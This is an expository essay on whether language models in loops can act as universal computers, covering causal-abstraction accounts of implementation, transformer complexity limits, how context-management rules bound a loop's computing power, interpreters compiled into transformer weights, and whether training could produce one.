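Some readers will suspect that the untrained-network result is a trick of labelling. If researchers can choose any vectors to stand for the symbols, perhaps they could make anything look like a computer. Philosophers have had this argument about physical systems in general. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes early theories that held that a physical system implements a computation if its states map onto the computation's states and the transitions match. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that this condition is so weak that it makes implementation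 trivial.

Even a rock can seem to run a program if we choose labels for its states to fit. U15,2, started on a blank tape, goes through states A, B, C and G. Suppose a rock in the sun warms from 20.1 to 20.2, 20.3 and 20.4 degrees over the same four steps. If we label these temperatures A, B, C and G, the rock has gone through the right states in the right order. With enough distinct temperatures, the same method would work for any finite run of any program.

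David Chalmers replied that a system implements a computation only if it has separate parts that correspond to the parts of the computation, and the causal relations between them match too. One matching sequence of states is therefore not enough, because the right states must also occur under other inputs. If U15,2 reads a 1 in state B, it goes back to A. The labels on the rock fit only the run that happened, because the rock has no part corresponding to the tape square that one could change to send it back to 20.1 degrees.

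By this standard, the 2023 loop with the lookup table implements U15,2. The entry `op` corresponds to the machine's state, and the numbered entries correspond to the tape squares. If someone changes a square from 0 to 1 just before the loop reads it, the loop fetches a different row and moves to the state that U15,2 would move to. The loop with the untrained network meets the standard for a similar reason. People chose its codebook to fit, as with the labels on the rock, but they fitted it to the machine's rules and fixed it before any run began. The loop gives the right next step in every run, including runs nobody has looked at. Llama-4's loop also meets the standard. The universality results are therefore not trivial in Putnam's sense, even though they are easy to obtain.

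It's a separate matter whether the model inside the loop implements anything as structured as an interpreter. Geiger and colleagues offer a more exact version of Chalmers's condition. Let L be the network, H the proposed computation, and τ a translation from states of L to states of H. Let i be a change that someone makes to the network, and ω(i) the matching change to the computation. Then L implements H if

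τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for all the relevant changes. In other words, changing the network and translating the outcome gives the same result as making the matching change in the computation. Geiger and colleagues describe a network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, both "same" or both "different". The network implements a simple procedure that compares each pair and then compares the two verdicts. To see this, the researchers only had to rotate the space of activations in one layer.

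The triviality problem returns if the translation can be arbitrarily complicated. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, any neural network can then be mapped onto any algorithm. They found perfect mappings even for language models with random weights. Saying that a model contains an interpreter under some translation therefore proves nothing. Geiger and colleagues accept that their definition depends on which translations are allowed, and there is no agreed rule for choosing them.

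Chalmers's point about other inputs also suggests a test that doesn't require access to a model's activations. If a model follows the rules given in its input, it should also respond correctly when given different rules. The 29-row table fails this test. If instruction B is changed to write a 0 instead of a 1, the table has no row for the new prompt. The untrained network doesn't receive the rules as input, so changing one would require training the codebook again, and moving the vectors for that rule could break others that share its symbols.

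Llama-4's rules are lines of text in its prompt, which anyone can edit. If the model's output changed to match many different edits, that would clearly distinguish it from both the table and the untrained network. The 1,857 checks don't show this, because they cover one rule set and a prompt that an automated search had tuned to that set. A simple follow-up would shuffle the right-hand sides of the rules, leave the rest of the prompt unchanged and count how many of the new rules the model gets right. Even a high score wouldn't show how far the ability extends beyond looking up a line and copying its output.

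## The case that the memory rules decide what the loop can compute

The loop can remain universal when a 29-row table or an untrained network replaces the language model, so its computing power must come largely from somewhere else. One candidate is the context manager, which controls what the model sees and what the loop keeps.

### What one forward pass can't do

A forward pass goes through a fixed number of layers, and each layer works on all positions in the text at once. A model with 100 layers therefore does 100 rounds of parallel work, whether the prompt has ten tokens or 100,000. Some problems seem to need more rounds as they get longer. Suppose someone puts a ball under one of five cups and swaps pairs of cups n times. A finite automaton with five states can track the ball by updating its state after each swap, but nobody knows how to find the ball's final position in a number of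 rounds that stays the same as n grows.

In one pass, a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. This class contains the problems solvable by circuits of fixed depth whose gates can compare counts, for example by outputting 1 when at least half of their inputs are 1. The number of gates can grow no faster than some power of the input's length. Strobl and colleagues list several proofs that transformers are limited to TC⁰, under different assumptions about attention and numerical precision. The five-cup problem lies outside TC⁰ if TC⁰ is smaller than a related class, NC¹. Most complexity theorists believe it is smaller, but nobody has proved it.

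A model can get around the limit by writing out its intermediate steps, which are called a chain of thought. If it writes down the ball's position after every swap, each forward pass has to handle only one swap. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this helps, depending on how many tokens the model writes for an input of length n.

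| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing outside TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | Nothing that needs more memory than log n |
| Proportional to n | Everything a finite automaton can, and nothing that needs more memory than n |
| Up to some power of n | Exactly P, the problems that a Turing machine can solve in a number of steps up to some power of n |

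(The memory limits ignore constant factors.) For an input of 1,000 tokens, a logarithmic chain is about ten tokens long, and Merrill and Sabharwal know of no concrete problem that it would help with. Their general result is

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n),

where CoT(t(n)) is the set of problems that some transformer can solve after writing t(n) tokens. The left side means that t tokens are enough to imitate t steps of a Turing machine, although the proof needs small changes to the standard transformer. The right side means that a model writing t tokens can't do more than a Turing machine whose memory is about that size.

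In the proof of the left side, each token records one step of the machine, and the tape never appears in the text. To read the current square, the model has to look up the last step at which the head was there. It tracks the head by averaging all the moves so far, counting right as +1 and left as −1. The average is the head's position divided by the number of steps, so square 2 appears as 2/4 at step 4 and as 2/8 at step 8. The layer-norm hash removes this dependence on the step number. For position x at step i, it scales the vector (x/i, 1/i, −x/i, −1/i) to length 1, which gives the same result for every i.

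The fractions get closer together as the run goes on. After a million steps, neighbouring squares differ by a millionth, so the model needs more digits to tell them apart. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore let the model's numerical precision grow in proportion to log(n + t). They also let the model attend to everything it has read and written, so its context window grows too.

### One model or a family of models

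A released model has a fixed context window and fixed precision. *Position* (Cui, Wei and He, 2026) argues that a proof that lets either grow describes a family of models, with larger models for longer inputs. Turing-completeness requires that each computable function have a single system that computes it on inputs of any length. In the paper's view, a proof about a family shows how large a model must be for a given input, which is useful but does not establish Turing-completeness.

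They compare these proofs with a result about circuits that Savage published in 1972. If a Turing machine solves a problem in T(n) steps, then for each input length n there is a circuit of size proportional to T(n)² that solves the problem for inputs of that length. Each circuit handles only one input length, so nobody concludes that it is a general-purpose computer. A family of circuits, one for each length, can even solve problems that no computer can. If no single procedure has to generate all the circuits, the nth one could have the answer to "does the nth program ever stop?" built in.

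Cui and colleagues sort the literature by these assumptions. Every work they place in the family group needs a larger window for longer inputs, and all but two also let precision grow or leave it unlimited. The only fixed-model results they name are the two Schuurmans constructions, from 2023 and 2024.

There are technical reasons for letting precision grow. A transformer often needs to spread its attention evenly over a string, giving each of n tokens a weight of 1/n. If these weights had eight binary digits after the point and the model rounded down, they would all be zero on any string longer than 256 tokens. Strobl and colleagues cite this problem as a reason many proofs use logarithmic precision. They consider letting the model's parameters depend on n a stronger assumption, because a model would then have to learn different parameters for different maximum lengths.

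Cui and colleagues credit a blog post, Akhlaghpour's *Are Transformers Turing-Complete?* (2024), with prompting their work, but they disagree with Akhlaghpour about the window. In a first version from April 2023, Akhlaghpour argued that transformers can't be Turing-complete because a finite automaton can simulate any of them. Akhlaghpour later withdrew this argument, reasoning that a transformer has no built-in maximum length and can in principle process any sequence, even if badly. Akhlaghpour also accepts any finite precision, since one can always switch to more digits, just as one can switch to a computer with more memory. Akhlaghpour's remaining criticism is that authors make mistakes or change the transformer too much. By Akhlaghpour's count, five of the sixteen papers in the essay wrongly claim Turing-completeness and eight present models that differ from transformers in critical ways,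 with one paper in both groups.

Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, give the best reply to the family argument. They keep the number of weights and the precision fixed. For longer inputs, they change only the length of the window and the positional encoding, which represents how far back each token is and is adjusted by an explicit formula. With a window of length s(n), where n is the input length and s(n) is at least n, their transformers can solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve with memory proportional to s(n). The construction treats the window as a queue, much as the Lag system treats its string. The oldest token is at the front, and each new token holds a tape symbol together with the machine's state.

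This family is much more like a single machine than Savage's circuits are, because one formula generates all its members. But someone still has to choose a window before the run starts, and choose again if the job turns out to need more memory. Li and Wang call a growing window the minimum requirement, because otherwise the transformer couldn't read its whole input. That is true of a model on its own, but in a loop, a long input can go through a small window piece by piece, as it does in the Lag system.

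A long window does make the simulation faster. The first construction writes about s(n) tokens for each step of the Turing machine. *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (Li and Wang, 2025) later reduced this to about s(n)^c, where c can be as small as one likes if the model is large enough. With a tape of a million squares and c = 0.1, that would be about four tokens per step, ignoring constant factors.

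### What each memory rule allows

For a fixed model, Cui and colleagues describe the loop as a triple (T, D, C). T is the transformer, which turns a window of N tokens into probabilities for the next token. D is the decoding rule that selects one, such as greedy decoding. C is the context manager, which keeps a stored string r. One step of the loop is

w = C_w(r), x̂ = D(T(w)), r′ = C_r(x̂, r).

The context manager makes a window w from the stored string r, the model and decoding rule produce a token x̂ from that window, and the context manager then updates r. Only r can grow. An unrestricted context manager could do all the computing itself, so Cui and colleagues consider only simple ones. These have a fixed amount of working memory, store everything else in simple structures such as queues, and carry out fixed operations such as removing a few tokens from the front.

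One simple rule is to summarise the text when it has nearly filled the window. The context manager adds an instruction to do this, and the model's summary replaces the text it covers. The loop then continues with the summary and the next input.

If each half of the string in the matching task has four binary digits and the summary of the first half has three, there are 16 possible first halves but only 8 possible summaries, so at least two halves must share a summary. If 0110 and 0111 both become 101, and the rest of the input is #0110, the model receives the same text in both cases and must get one of them wrong. A better way of summarising could change which halves share a summary, but some always would.

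Longer summaries raise this limit but don't remove it. The loop's whole memory has to fit into N tokens, so the loop has a fixed number of possible states and can do no more than a finite automaton. Cui and colleagues prove this by simulating the loop on a Turing machine that reads its input once and uses a fixed amount of tape. Besides matching, this rules out recognising palindromes and checking binary addition when the inputs can be arbitrarily long. The proof covers any transformer with a fixed window and fixed precision, however well trained, even if it picks its tokens at random.

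For a window of 128,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, the limit is about 2.1 million bits, or 266 kilobytes. A summary in ordinary English would hold far less, because most sequences of tokens aren't English.

*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) proves that summarising is as powerful as any method that keeps all the work in a single context, and that it can solve every problem solvable with memory S(n). S(n) is also the length of the window, which must be at least as long as the input, so the summaries can grow as the window does. This is consistent with the previous result, which assumes a fixed window.

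Yang and colleagues propose using several contexts. When the model calls itself on a subtask, the loop code sets the current text aside and opens a fresh context. When the subtask is finished, the loop code adds only the answer to the saved text. With windows of length proportional to S(n), this method can solve any problem that takes up to 2^O(S(n)) steps. That is believed to go well beyond what summarising can do. The number of nested calls may also grow exponentially.

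With a fixed window, the texts set aside form a stack, which can grow without limit but is accessible only at the top. Such a loop is a pushdown automaton (a finite automaton with a stack) if it reads its input once. It can check whether the second half of a string is the first half in reverse. After it reads 011#, where # marks the midpoint, the digit it needs first is the last one it stored, which is on top of the stack. To check for an exact copy, it would first need the 0 at the bottom, and no pushdown automaton can recognize exact copies of strings of every length.

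Another simple rule works like the Lag system but appends only one token for each token it deletes, so the string can't grow. Cui and colleagues show that such a loop can compute exactly what a Turing machine can compute with memory proportional to n. That includes matching, since Bacon's machine for the task needed only the squares that held its input.

The transformer in their proof has one layer, reads two tokens, and works as a lookup table. It assigns each pair of symbols its own switch, and the output layer stores the right answer for each switch. With K symbols, this takes K² switches, or 62,001 for the 249 symbols of the smaller Lag system.

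A user could get more memory under this rule by padding the input with blanks, but would have to know in advance how many blanks the computation needs. No general method can compute that number.

Schuurmans and colleagues showed that letting the model append up to two tokens for each one deleted removes the limit. Cui and colleagues sketch a way to do this with a model that produces only one token per call. The context manager calls the model twice on the same pair of symbols, each time with a different marker to indicate which of the two outputs to produce. It deletes a token only after the second call.

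| What the context manager does | The most that any fixed model can compute | Can match halves of any length |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces old text with a summary | What a finite automaton can | No |
| Keeps suspended contexts in a stack | What a pushdown automaton can | No |
| Appends one token, deletes one | What a Turing machine can with memory proportional to the input | Yes |
| Appends up to two tokens, deletes one | Anything computable | Yes |
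| Reads and writes squares of a tape | Anything computable | Yes |

Cui and colleagues conclude that context management affects a loop's computational power more than the transformer does. They are right about the upper limits, which apply to every model with a fixed window. But reaching those limits requires a suitable model, because one that always produced the same token would compute nothing of interest under any of these rules.

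Experiments suggest that the memory rule also matters in practice. Yang and colleagues trained three versions of a transformer with 3.18 million weights to reproduce an exact solver's search through Go positions on a 4×4 board. On new positions like those in training, the version that kept everything in a single growing text reproduced the whole search 73.4% of the time, the version that could erase earlier reasoning and keep summaries did so 71.0% of the time, and the version that used recursive calls did so 91.8% of the time. When the searches were longer than those in training, the figures were 1.0%, 5.6% and 38.5%.

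All three versions named the right winner in over 96% of the familiar positions, so most of the difference was in how faithfully they followed the procedure. They had the same architecture and number of training updates, but each was trained separately on differently arranged text. The results therefore reflect how easy each format is to learn as well as what each memory rule allows.

### What a loop needs in order to be universal

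Comparing the memory rules that allow universal computation with those that don't suggests six conditions. A loop that meets all six can compute anything computable, as long as the model correctly applies the rules of some universal machine.

The storage must be able to grow during the run, with no limit set in advance. Summarising fails this condition, and so does appending one token for each one deleted.

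The loop must also be able to retrieve anything it has stored. A stack doesn't allow this without discarding whatever is on top. A queue like the Lag system's does, though the wait can be very long. Storage with numbered places is faster, but if the model has to write out each number in full, a fixed window in theory limits how many places it can name. Schuurmans's 2023 loop avoids this limit by having the model output only whether to move left or right.

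A loop that simulates a machine has to write back every symbol exactly, whereas people can often work from the gist of a document. If an agent's running total is 7,431 but its notes say "about 7,400", every later step starts from the wrong number.

The loop also needs conditional control, meaning that its next step depends on what it has just read. In both Schuurmans constructions, the model selects that step.

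Decoding has to be stable, so that the same prompt always gets the same, correct output. Schuurmans and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of token is, to zero and fix any other random seeds. Even if only one call in 10,000 goes wrong at random, a run of 10,000 calls has about a 37% chance of containing no errors. The loop code could make each call three times and take the majority answer, which would reduce an independent error rate of 1% to about 0.03%. Voting wouldn't help with a prompt that the model always gets wrong.

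Finally, the loop needs a halting condition that depends on the computation. A Turing machine has computed an answer only once it stops, and no general method can predict how long that will take, so a loop that always stops after 500 steps can't run every program. The Lag system halts when the model produces one of a set of special symbols. Schuurmans and colleagues note that in ordinary use, decoding also ends when it reaches a maximum length.

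### The memory of current agents

An agent is a model in a loop that can take actions, such as editing files or running programs. Cui and colleagues cite May 2026 documentation for three coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. Each has a command, `/compact` or `/compress`, that replaces part of the earlier conversation with a summary. This is the summarising rule, so an agent with no other memory would be a finite automaton. It would fail both the growth and exactness conditions.

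Files can meet both requirements. If an agent can create, read and overwrite files, the text in them survives compaction unchanged, and the total can grow as far as the disk allows. The agent can also open any file whose name it has. But the loop also needs a record of its current step. If that record is only in the conversation and the summary leaves it out, it will be lost even though the data is still on the disk. A simple precaution is to record the current step in a file that the loop code always adds to the prompt.

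Retrieval systems search a collection of texts and put the most relevant ones into the prompt. A read-only collection adds no working memory, however large it is, because the loop can't write to it. It works more like an extra set of fixed rules.

Some agents also save new information to the store they search. This lets the store grow, but a search by similarity may not reach every item. For example, "square 4117 holds 0" and "square 4171 holds 0" are almost the same text, so a query about one could easily return the other. Looking items up by exact name avoids this problem.

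How well agents meet the other conditions depends on their settings and on the model. Random sampling violates the stability condition, and a provider's changes to the model during a long job can violate it too. A cap on the number of steps violates the halting condition, though it is a sensible precaution against runaway costs. Yang and colleagues also limited the number of iterations when they ran their recursive model, though their theory has no such limit.

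Cui and colleagues point out that a loop whose context manager can execute Python programs is Turing-complete whatever model it contains. The context manager could ignore the model and pass the user's program straight to Python. Such an agent can be extremely useful, because the model can write programs that the user couldn't. But its universality comes from Python, so it isn't evidence about the model.

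### The objection that every computer is finite

Since a laptop is strictly a finite automaton too, it's fair to ask why it should count against a loop that it is one.

If a laptop runs out of space during a job, its owner can attach another disk, and the same processor can continue with the same program. But attaching a disk to a loop that only summarises achieves nothing, even if the disk holds a terabyte, nearly four million times the 266 kilobytes that fit in the model's window. The context manager has no rule for using the disk, so the owner would have to change the context manager or get a model with a longer window.

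Akhlaghpour could answer that a longer window is just another memory upgrade. That's a fair description of Li and Wang's transformer, where a formula supplies the new positional encoding and the weights stay the same. It fits a trained model less well, because the weights come from training on texts of limited length, and nothing guarantees that the model will handle much longer ones correctly, even if it can accept them.

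The objection does succeed against limits that are too large to matter. Strictly speaking, an agent that finds its place in a file by line number has bounded memory, because a fixed window can't hold an address of unlimited length. But a twenty-digit line number takes only a few tokens and would be enough for any file that fits on a real disk. The 266-kilobyte limit, by contrast, is a practical problem, because many software projects are larger.

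Cui and colleagues want theorists to state their results in terms of explicit budgets, such as how much memory and how many steps a task takes, and to study which solutions models can learn and use reliably.

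## Whether training would put an interpreter in the weights

The memory rule limits what a loop can compute, but it doesn't determine whether the model inside the loop has learned an interpreter or only narrow rules. Training can produce an interpreter only if a transformer's weights can hold one. Several researchers have shown that this is possible by constructing such weights themselves.

### A transformer that runs one instruction per pass

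Giannou, Rajput and colleagues (2023), in *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, chose a transformer's weights so that each pass through the network carries out one instruction of a program. The program is in the input, a row of vectors with three regions: a scratchpad for the current step, a memory for data and a list of commands. A loop feeds the whole output of each pass back in as the next input. That output is vectors rather than text, so the system is not yet a language model writing tokens.

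The simplest version has one kind of instruction, SUBLEQ(A, B, C). It subtracts the number at address A from the number at address B and stores the result at B. If the result is zero or less, the program jumps to instruction C, and otherwise it continues to the next one. This instruction alone is enough to write any program. For example, two subtractions can add 5 to 7. If x holds 5, y holds 7 and z holds 0, subtracting x from z leaves −5 in z, and subtracting z from y then leaves 12 in y.

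The scratchpad contains a program counter, the address of the next instruction. The transformer uses attention to fetch that instruction. Every column of the input carries its address in binary, with −1 in place of 0. In a row of eight columns, address 5 is (1, −1, 1), address 4 is (1, −1, −1) and address 2 is (−1, 1, −1). Attention scores each column by multiplying its address by the program counter, entry by entry, and adding the products. The column whose address matches the counter always scores highest. If the counter is at 5, column 5 scores 3, column 4 scores 1 and column 2 scores −3.

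Attention then returns a weighted average of the columns, with larger weights for higher scores. A setting λ controls how much of the weight goes to the top-scoring column. With λ = 10, a column that scores 1 gets about two billionths of the weight of the column that scores 3, so the average is almost a perfect copy of the right instruction.

The same kind of lookup fetches the numbers at A and B. The feedforward layers, which work on each column separately, subtract one number from the other, and another attention step writes the result back. The feedforward layers also use the sign of the result to choose between C and the program counter plus one, and the next pass starts from the chosen address.

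The network's depth depends on how much computation one instruction requires, so a longer program needs more passes through the network but no more layers. Giannou and colleagues also built a version whose instructions can call functions such as matrix multiplication. With 13 layers or fewer, their networks could run a calculator, a linear algebra library and an algorithm that trains another model by backpropagation.

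This network is an interpreter because the same weights run every program. Other constructions put a single program into the weights. In *Efficiently Representing Algorithms With Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (2026), for example, each line of the program has its own group of attention heads, so a different program needs a different network. Both kinds of transformer can execute an algorithm, but only the interpreter can run a new one supplied in its input.

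*Loom* (Turkcan, 2026) fits 22 kinds of instruction into 8 layers. The instructions share one subtraction circuit and differ in what they feed into it. Subtracting zero from a number, for instance, copies it. Turkcan checked the subtraction on all 65,536 pairs of 8-bit numbers. The standard version has 4.7 million weights and room for 928 instructions, and a Sudoku solver written in C compiles to 284. Attention never copies perfectly, so the last layer rounds each stored bit back to 1 or −1, which stops small errors from building up over thousands of passes.

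### Percepta's WebAssembly interpreter

The looped transformers pass vectors from one step to the next, whereas a language model has to write tokens. *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026), a post for the applied-AI company Percepta, describes an interpreter inside a transformer that writes tokens in the usual way. The interpreter runs WebAssembly, a low-level instruction set that programmers can compile C and other languages into.

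The model reads a program and writes an execution trace, a record of what each instruction did. To compute 3 + 5, the program puts 3 on a stack, puts 5 on top of it, adds the two and outputs the result. The trace contains 03, 05 and 08, each with a note of how the stack changed, followed by the output and a halt. According to Tzamos, no instruction takes more than five tokens.

A transformer can't edit text it has already written, so the trace also has to serve as the memory. To read a variable, the model looks back to the latest line that wrote to it. To find its place in the program, it adds up all the moves recorded so far. Attention can average the moves, much as it does in Merrill and Sabharwal's construction for tracking the head of a Turing machine. The model then multiplies the average by the number of tokens to get the total.

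Looking up earlier tokens gets slower as the trace grows, because ordinary attention compares the current token with every earlier one. The millionth token needs a million comparisons. In Percepta's model, each attention head represents an earlier token by only two numbers, as a point on a plane. A query is a direction, and the best match is the point furthest in that direction. That point always lies on the convex hull, the outline a rubber band would make if stretched around all the points. A program that keeps the hull's points in order can find the best match in a number of steps proportional to log t for a trace of t tokens, or about 20 steps for a million tokens.

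Two numbers are enough to look up any address exactly. Give address j the key (2j, −j²) and a request for address i the query (i, 1). The score is

2ij − j² = i² − (i − j)²,

which is highest when j = i. If the request is for address 3, then addresses 2, 3 and 4 score 8, 9 and 8.

Tzamos claims that the model generates more than 30,000 tokens a second on an ordinary processor and runs correctly for millions of steps. He also claims 100% accuracy on hard Sudoku benchmarks, including a famously difficult puzzle by Arto Inkala that the model solved in under three minutes. At 30,000 tokens a second, three minutes allows a trace of 5.4 million tokens. The same processor could run the Sudoku solver much faster without the transformer, so the speed matters mainly for comparing this design with other transformers.

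### Whether Percepta trained the weights

Tzamos writes that Percepta built "compilation machinery" to generate the interpreter's weights, and he describes no training data, loss function or training run for it, although he also says the model "learns an interpreter whose behavior is encoded in its weights". Percepta's public code repository is described as "Compile programs directly into transformer weights", and an outside developer's partial port of that code, *mlx-transformer-vm*, lists analytical weight construction among the parts still to be copied. Percepta therefore calculated the weights, so its result is evidence about what a transformer can hold, not about what training finds.

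Percepta's fast lookup would also be hard to train directly. It returns only the best match, and a small change to a key usually doesn't change which match is best. The output then stays the same, so the gradient for that key is zero and gradient descent can't adjust it. A commenter raised this problem in the forum thread *Executing programs inside transformers with exponentially faster inference* (2026). Tzamos suggests averaging over the few best matches instead, and reports, without giving figures, that models with two-dimensional heads train efficiently.

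*Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?*, on austegard.com, describes the fullest independent rebuild. A software architect had an AI agent reconstruct the design from the original post alone. The result had 12 kinds of instruction and 964 compiled weights. On every test program, its trace matched an ordinary interpreter's token for token. The tests covered loops and branches, with programs such as Fibonacci numbers and multiplication by repeated addition. With 50,000 entries in memory, the fast lookup was 35 times faster than a full scan. The agent wrote the account, and nobody has peer-reviewed it.

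A later version, *llm-as-computer* by oaustegard, has 55 kinds of instruction and a reported top speed of 126 million steps a second. That leaves about eight nanoseconds per step, too short for a transformer's matrix multiplications. The figure probably comes from an optimised program that does the equivalent lookups directly, so it doesn't confirm Percepta's speed.

Another rebuild, *WASM Interpreter Transformer*, passes all 50 of its test programs, but it is much less clearly an interpreter. Before each run, ordinary software works out where each variable gets its value and supplies that information to the transformer. None of the 19 supported operations is a jump, so every program runs once from top to bottom. With loops and branches, the source of a variable's value could change during the run, and an analysis done beforehand couldn't always identify it.

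The agent at austegard.com had also tried to train a network to execute programs before it compiled one. The trained network learned to fetch both operands from the stack, but it didn't learn to add them reliably. Starting with easier examples raised the number of perfect traces from 0 to 39 out of 50. When the agent calculated the weights instead, the design worked immediately, which suggests that the architecture hadn't been the obstacle. The agent's explanation was that addition was a small part of the training objective, and the network could do well on most tokens without it. This was one small network trained without a graphics processor, so the result is weak evidence of what larger training runs could achieve.

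A language model can contain an interpreter that it did not learn. *LM2* (Chawla and Dhiman, 2026) reports that the Qwenputer project compiled a 32-bit processor into extra layers of Qwen3.5-4B, a pretrained conversational model. A successor, QwenPU, can run a tiny story-writing model on that processor, using about 53,000 tokens of the large model for each token of story. Chawla and Dhiman's own system trains a small story generator and compiles its calculations directly into added layers, so it needs only one token per character. The added layers share no learned parameters with the conversational model, and they suppress its original layers while they write. Finding an interpreter in a model's weights would therefore support the optimists only if training had put it there.

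### What training on worked steps can teach

The theoretical case for learning is strongest when the training data include every step of a computation. Malach (2023), in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, proved that for any function a Turing machine can compute efficiently, there is a dataset from which a linear next-token predictor can learn to approximate it. This very simple model gives every token in the text a weight for each possible continuation and chooses the continuation with the highest total.

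The exclusive-or function shows why the steps matter. Its value is 1 if exactly one of two digits, a and b, is 1. A linear predictor can't compute it in a single step. But suppose the training examples include a digit c before the answer, which is 1 only if a and b are both 1. The predictor can learn to output c = 1 when a + b is above 1.5, and then to answer 1 when a + b − 2c is above 0.5. Both rules are linear, so the extra token lets a linear predictor compute the function in two steps.

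Errors add up across steps, so each step has to be very accurate. In Malach's theorem, if learning a single step to an error rate of ε takes m(ε) examples, then learning a trace of T steps to the same error rate takes m(ε/T). Under this theorem, a 1,000-step trace needs an error rate of one in 100,000 at each step to be entirely right 99% of the time.

The function can also be "run this program on this input for up to 1,000 steps", because a universal machine can do that efficiently. Malach's theorem therefore covers an interpreter's behaviour on runs of limited length. But the proof allows a separate predictor, with its own weights, for each position in the trace, so the predictor for step 8 has to relearn anything the predictor for step 7 has learned about addition. The theorem shows that training can produce the right outputs without the steps sharing any machinery. It also guarantees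 a low error rate only on examples drawn in the same way as the training data. Someone who can already run the programs must also write out the traces, which Malach acknowledges is often impractical.

A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so what it learns at one step can carry over to others. Hou, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs*, tested this by training transformers on traces that resemble a Turing machine's tape. Each line is a copy of the previous one with a small change. For 4324 + 139, the model writes:

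```
432e+13j(1,3)
43c+1d(0,63)
4d+b(0,463)
e+^(0,4463)
```

Letters mark the digits in the current column, with a for 0, b for 1 and so on up to j for 9. The brackets contain the carry and the answer so far. In the first line, e and j stand for 4 and 9, which add to 13, so the model writes a 3 and carries 1. In the second line, the model drops those two digits and adds 2, 3 and the carry to get 6. When no columns remain, the brackets contain the answer, 4463.

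Hou and colleagues trained a transformer with 150 million weights on numbers of up to 50 digits. On a test of 288 additions with 100-digit numbers, it got 98% right. Models for multiplication by a one-digit or three-digit number reached 97% at the same lengths. Limiting some attention heads to the nearest few tokens helped, because it makes copying long strings more reliable. Results at greater lengths varied a lot with the random starting weights.

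The model can't have memorised the answers to 100-digit additions, so it must have learned a procedure that works beyond its training lengths. But that procedure was always addition, so training could have put it directly into the weights, like a program compiled into a transformer, without the model needing an interpreter.

Hou and colleagues came closer to an interpreter by training transformers to execute randomly generated Turing machines, and they report that the transformers extrapolated from 50 input tokens to over 100. However, a transformer that had stored a machine's rule table during training could also run that machine for longer. The evidence for an interpreter would be much stronger if a single model read the rules of a machine it had not seen in training and applied them correctly. Hou and colleagues also prove that a transformer's weights can be set to simulate any Turing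 machine, but that is again a result about what weights can hold.

Turkcan cites a proof by Back de Luca and colleagues that two-layer networks can learn exactly, through training, how to carry out an instruction that subtracts and branches. An instruction of this kind is the core of Giannou and colleagues' interpreter, and repeating it is enough for a universal computer. The proof uses a theory of training that describes extremely wide networks. A full interpreter would also have to learn to fetch its instructions and write back the results.

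Traces of ordinary software show a model the intermediate steps of many different programs. Hou and colleagues note that Nye and colleagues trained models to write out intermediate steps in 2021, with strong results on executing code similar to the training examples. Meta later trained its Code World Model (2025) on records of how variables change while Python programs run. Because the program differs from one example to the next and the model has to predict the intermediate states, a reusable way of executing code would improve its predictions. That doesn't establish that such a model has one, because familiar operations recur throughout ordinary software.

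### Shortcuts

Doubters can point to cases in which training finds a way to avoid executing the steps. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) studies transformers that must compute in a single pass what a finite automaton would do over T steps. It proves that a very wide range of automata have shortcuts, which are methods that get the same result with far fewer layers than steps. Its experiments show that gradient descent finds these shortcuts.

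A model asked for the final value of x in "x = 7, y = 2, x = 4, y = 1" can attend directly to the last assignment to x instead of executing all four assignments in order. It can also tell whether a string's length is a multiple of three by counting all the symbols at once and taking the remainder, without tracking the three states of an automaton.

These methods are correct and aren't memorised answers, but each depends on a feature specific to its task. Finding the last assignment to a variable, for example, doesn't help with remainders. A model that had learned only such methods would have no general way to follow a new rule table in its prompt.

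Not every task has a very shallow shortcut. Tracking the ball under five cups, for example, probably has none. Giannou and colleagues point out that if every automaton had such a shortcut, complexity classes that most theorists believe are different would be the same.

A shortcut also loses much of its advantage when the model writes out its intermediate steps, because each pass then has to compute only one step. The experiments on shortcuts are therefore stronger evidence against an interpreter forming in models that answer immediately than in models trained on traces like those of Hou and colleagues.

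An interpreter can use shortcuts too. Percepta's model works out its place in the program from all its past moves at once, instead of carrying it from one step to the next. It is an interpreter because this method works for any program it receives. So a researcher who found that a trained model skipped steps would still need to check whether the same method worked across programs.

When a trained model fails to learn a general method, the cause may be the architecture or the training. Compilers help researchers separate these possibilities. *ALTA* (2024) describes a programming language and a compiler that turns its programs into transformer weights. The programmer specifies variables, the attention heads that move information between positions, and a function that updates the variables. If a compiled transformer solves a task that a trained transformer with the same architecture can't, the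 architecture isn't the cause of the failure.

A compiler is less useful for recognising whether training has produced an interpreter. ALTA's compiler can generate only a small fraction of the possible weights. It has limited support for numerical computation and can't model probabilistic outputs, though trained networks handle both readily. Training might find the same algorithm in a form that no compiler would produce, so a trained model could contain an interpreter without resembling Loom or Percepta's transformer.

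### What training would have to reward

Optimists expect training to produce an interpreter because one interpreter can take fewer weights than a separate rule for each program. Suppose an interpreter takes 964 weights, like the small one at austegard.com, and a narrow rule for a single program takes 50. The interpreter then takes fewer weights than the separate rules once there are 20 or more programs.

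*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) gives this idea a mathematical form. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it, and the weight norm measures the overall size of a network's weights. Its claim is that the smallest possible norm matches the complexity. One of its proofs uses a looped transformer that writes a stored program into its context and executes it with a fixed interpreter. The interpreter adds a fixed amount to the norm, so the rest of the norm depends on the program's length. Many training methods include weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and a network that minimised such a penalty would favour short programs over long lists of answers.

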